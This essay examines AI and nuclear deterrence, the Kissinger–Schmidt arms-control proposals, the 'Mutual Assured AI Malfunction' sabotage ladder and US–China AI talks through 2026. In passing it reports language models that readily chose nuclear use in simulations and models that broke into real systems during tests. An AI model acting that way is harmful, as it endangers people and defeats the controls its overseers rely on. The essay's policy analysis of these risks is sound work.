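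He adds that the danger would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts assume, as AI already has. To show how widely experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. Nine years after the survey, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Progress in mathematics doesn't improve batteries, so his doubts about tracking submarines are still credible, but they are more reliable as a description of 2026 than as a forecast.

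Horowitz also questions the claim that AI would leave leaders less time to decide. Jaworek reports that Schmidt warned at the Nuclear Threat Initiative that "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk". But an algorithm that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. They might not be able to rely on it, though. Its makers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because real ones are too rare, and an enemy might find ways to fool it.

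Overconfidence makes this worse. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot missile system trusted its mistaken identification of friendly aircraft, with fatal results. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction. Neither case involved machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, but operators of automated systems would still need Petrov's scepticism. Horowitz expects them to be least sceptical when a technology is new and people overrate it. Later they may trust it too little and ignore good warnings, until experience corrects their expectations.

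Automation might even strengthen deterrence. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz that found nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less chance to back down. But automation also increases the risk of accidental nuclear war. The phrase "AI will weaken deterrence" leaves out the possibility that a state could deter deliberate attacks better while facing this greater risk.

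Horowitz thinks it is hard to make even a weak claim from the evidence about whether AI has already weakened nuclear deterrence, because militaries have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems. The evidence of weaker deterrence is stronger for cyberattacks, which AI has made cheaper and more common. But states were struggling to deter those before 2021, and the British figures don't separate attacks by governments from attacks by criminals.

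### How the authors' thinking moved

Kissinger and Schmidt later became more hopeful about AI as a strategist. In 2021 they had treated its alien logic mainly as a danger, but they came to see it as a possible advantage too. They wrote *Genesis* with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and it was published in 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. In that book and a related Foreign Affairs essay, "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", the three argued that AI could make strategy more objective because it has no fear or favouritism. They still wanted people to be responsible for the use of force.

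Payne's results count against this. His models generally discussed nuclear weapons as tools, without horror, and used them readily. He suggests that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a system without fear may not share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Such a system may therefore give worse advice even if it judges the odds more accurately.

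Schmidt said at the Nuclear Threat Initiative that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward", and in March 2025 he helped to propose one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which Horowitz's analysis leaves out. They argue that no great power would let a rival build it alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say that it already exists.

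The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training of the AI.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the data centres or their power plants.
4. Missiles destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This partly answers the problem that Schmidt and his co-authors raised in 2021. Nobody can count an AI's capabilities, but satellites can watch a giant data centre much as they watch a missile silo. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as normal construction and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

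The main objection is that a rival can't tell from seeing the building how close the project inside is to superintelligence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run can look much like an ordinary one. Under the proposal, a state can expect sabotage if any rival *believes* that its project poses an unacceptable risk, so peace depends on estimates that the 2021 book said AI would make unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They want rivals to agree in advance on what each step of sabotage means, and to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. They also list setting thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

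Their proposal also rewards acting early. Under mutual assured destruction, punishment follows an attack, so a state with secure weapons can wait. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, and a government that fears it is running out of time has a reason to launch missiles without trying covert sabotage first. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the strike would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, which deterrence is supposed to prevent.

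## What arms control did they call for, and how far have the United States and China gone?

In 2021 Schmidt and his co-authors proposed much milder measures than sabotage. In the security chapter, they recommended regular talks, fail-safe reviews, longer decision time, human control and nonproliferation. A sixth recommendation, which Gardels quotes, was that the leading AI and cyber powers should look for points on which their military doctrines already agree.

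Some of the other five come with conditions. The mechanism for lengthening decision time should keep irrevocable decisions at a pace "conducive to human thought and deliberation". The call for human control still allows states to automate their defences. Nonproliferation targets those who want the technology for "unacceptably destructive purposes", and the major AI powers should back it with diplomacy and the threat of force.

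A state can review its own systems and keep people in control of them without another state's agreement, though keeping people in control will make it worry about losing to a faster enemy. Lengthening decision time works only if both sides accept it, and nonproliferation requires the two main rivals to act together against everyone else.

### Why they wanted limits but opposed a halt

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wanted the major powers to compete "within a framework of verifiable limits", as quoted by Gizmodo, but none of the six recommendations includes a number or a threshold. They also opposed a halt by the United States and its allies, arguing that other states would carry on and that governments less concerned with democratic accountability would end up with the most powerful weapons. These positions are consistent because a limit that both sides can check also restrains the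 rival.

Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that each side in such talks would worry that warning its adversary about a danger might teach the adversary something it had not yet developed.

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It argued that they could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, would lack the compassion that sometimes stops people from killing, and would leave nobody clearly responsible for an unlawful death. Campaigners also fear that leaders will go to war more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher don't answer this case when they object to a halt, because the campaigners want a treaty that binds every state.

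Paul Scharre, who worked on military robotics at the Pentagon and has written two books on AI and war, gave a better answer on the Carnegie Council's podcast. He thinks armies can use autonomous weapons lawfully, and that the harder question is whether they will want to. A machine might learn to tell a rifle from a rake, but whether the person holding the rifle is a lawful target depends on context, and he expects that people will need to make that judgement for some time. But he considers a ban on all autonomy impractical because the technology is everywhere, and the main UN talks require every state to agree.

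A ban would also be very hard to verify. The only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be its software. The authors' own rule of human control would be hard to verify for the same reason.

### Why missiles were easier to limit

In October 2023, a month before his death, Kissinger returned to arms control in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with the political scientist Graham Allison. Kissinger and Allison (2023) recall that in 1946 the United States proposed to transfer its nuclear weapons to a UN authority, and the Soviet Union refused. They think Elon Musk's proposed six-month pause in AI development and Gary Marcus's proposed global governing body would fail for the same reason: leading states would have to give up some of their sovereignty. Narrower agreements did work in the Cold War. The two countries agreed not to interfere with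 each other's surveillance, to stop testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere and to limit missile defences.

They then give three reasons why AI will be harder to limit than nuclear weapons:

- Private companies lead its development, and they are racing one another. Governments led the development of the bomb.
- AI is digital, so an outsider can't easily count it or see where a state is using it.
- It moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. Restraints have to come before armed forces build AI into their systems.

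They cited experts who expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years, by 2028. In 2021, Schmidt had guessed that this would happen in about 2036.

Kissinger and Allison are less consistent about institutions. They dismiss a global governing body, then say that the world will eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency would demand less of states than a governing body, but they would still have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

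Scharre was wary of the nuclear comparison when he spoke to the Carnegie Council. He rejected the phrase "arms race", since the best independent estimates put AI at about 1 percent of American military spending. But he saw a useful parallel in the control of physical inputs. Nonproliferation slowed the spread of the bomb partly by controlling weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and developers of advanced AI need tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips. One company in Taiwan made those chips, using technology from only Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

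So inspectors can't count AI, but they might be able to count chips. The computing that goes into training a model is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed actually in use, times the length of the run. Take 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

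An inspector who knows how many chips a state has can therefore estimate the largest model it could have trained in a given time. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a closer check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would test whether the training they describe could have produced the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile them in secret.

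This would help enforce a limit on training very large models. It wouldn't measure what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. It also wouldn't help keep weapons under human control, because a drone can pick a target without a data centre.

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without verification. The United States developed permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code, and Scharre says it shared them with its competitors. It didn't want a rogue Soviet commander to fire a missile. The United States didn't need to check that the Soviet Union used the locks, because the Soviet Union wanted them too. Rivals could share methods for keeping an AI system under its owner's control in the same way, provided the methods don't also make the system a better weapon,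 a possibility that worried Kissinger.

### The talks before 2026

In December 2021 Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that there were no diplomatic discussions about keeping computers from starting a war. Kissinger said there was "not even the beginning" of an effort with China to work out possible restraints.

Kissinger and Allison asked Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. The two presidents met nearby that month and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.

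Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them "a mismatch". Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the dialogue as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated it as a way to manage security risks.

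In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This closely matches the book's rule, but nuclear weapons were the easiest case. The United States already had such a policy, and neither president offered a way to verify compliance.

The official dialogue then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. Unofficial contacts continued. In October 2025, American and Chinese participants in a digital-economy dialogue discussed AI, chips and ways for their governments to communicate more, according to their *Consensus Agreement* (NCUSCR, 2025). Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea that month, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes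 Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) dealt mainly with fentanyl, rare earths and trade.

### Three summits in 2026

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, a Chinese spokesman said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China's use of the phrase has as much to do with politics and economics as with the military balance, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The comparison of doctrines that the book recommended could usefully begin with this phrase.

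The September summit in Washington produced the most concrete result. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

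A channel like this could give leaders more time to decide, since they have a reason to wait if they can ask whether an attack was an accident. But each side has to know when to use it, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House also promised another exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the next meeting between the presidents. If so, the "dialogue" may so far have been only part of a summit.

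Washington also set a limit on the talks. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. There are three accounts of what they agreed on AI:

- Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).
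- China's account, which Thorbecke also quotes, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The phrase wasn't new. It was already in the headline of Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), a report on China's account of the September talks.
- The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went furthest. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.

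Bessent then gave a narrower version. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general ordered an offensive and AI then picked every target, that would satisfy the narrow version but not the broad one. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also weaker than the book's rule that a person must decide.

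No written statement from the talks contains the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work nine days after the summit. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer evidence of a shared commitment.

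Countries might break even a clear promise during a war. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that unrestricted submarine warfare caused much soul-searching after the First World War. But the United States adopted it against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. The Cold War partly supports him, since Washington and Moscow limited missiles while competing fiercely. But chip controls may make verification harder. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind, but if it catches up, the United States will lose its best means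 of counting China's chips.

The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. To turn their promises into rules, they will need officials who can do the technical work. Without agencies able to test models and define thresholds, leaders' approval yields "a channel rather than a process", as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts it. Trade negotiators now do most of the coordinating, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. It helps that they meet often, but they have more experience with tariffs than with warning systems.

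### Downloadable models and nonproliferation

The book's nonproliferation plan has fared worst. A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs large industrial plants and rare materials, which inspectors can look for and an enemy can threaten to destroy. Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the published weights.

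Companies in the United States, China and France all publish models this way, and many of the strongest come from Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. This complicates a plan for Washington and Beijing to jointly keep the technology from others, and the threat of force is of little use once thousands of people have copies. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the two governments still have to settle.

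Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models, which gave them a "narrow window" to agree on rules. But many more states and groups can now use a capable model than can train one. Chip controls can still delay the spread of capable models, because downloadable models usually trail the best private ones by some months. The delay is useful if defenders repair their networks in that time, though delaying the spread is a much smaller goal than the one in the book.

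### Did the book influence the talks, and did they come in time?

There is no direct evidence that the book influenced any of these talks. The best circumstantial case is that Kissinger himself did. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, he and Allison discussed AI with scientists in both governments, and the Biden–Xi meeting they asked for took place within weeks of their article. But the summit was already expected, and ChatGPT had made AI a pressing subject for governments. Kissinger was dead by 2026, and a simpler explanation for the renewed talks is that Trump's advisers had grown more worried about the newest models. The book did not prompt the American fail-safe review either. Congress ordered one in the defence act for 2022, which was nearly finished when the book came out.

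Schmidt had told the Council on Foreign Relations that he wanted the conversation to happen "before we do something really bad to each other". He pointed out that Kissinger's generation had worked out its nuclear doctrines only after Hiroshima. In his review for Project Syndicate, Nye also favoured dealing with the risks early.

By that standard the talks are still in time, since AI has not caused a war or a disaster on that scale. But the early Geneva meeting did not lead to regular talks, and Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel only in September 2026, after smaller warnings that summer, when models from four American companies broke into real systems during tests.

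| Recommendation | What governments have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | One official meeting in 2024; three Trump–Xi summits and a new AI dialogue in 2026 | A fixed schedule and technical staff on both sides |
| Comparison of doctrines | A joint promise of "strategic stability" | A shared meaning for the phrase |
| Fail-safe reviews | Congress ordered an American review | Any public sign of a Chinese one |
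| More decision time | An agreement to set up an AI incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications | A definition of an incident, and any rule for slowing decisions |
| Human control | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons; Bessent's account of a wider agreement | A written text for other weapons, and a way to check |
| Nonproliferation | American restrictions on chip sales to China | Joint action with China, and an answer to downloadable models |
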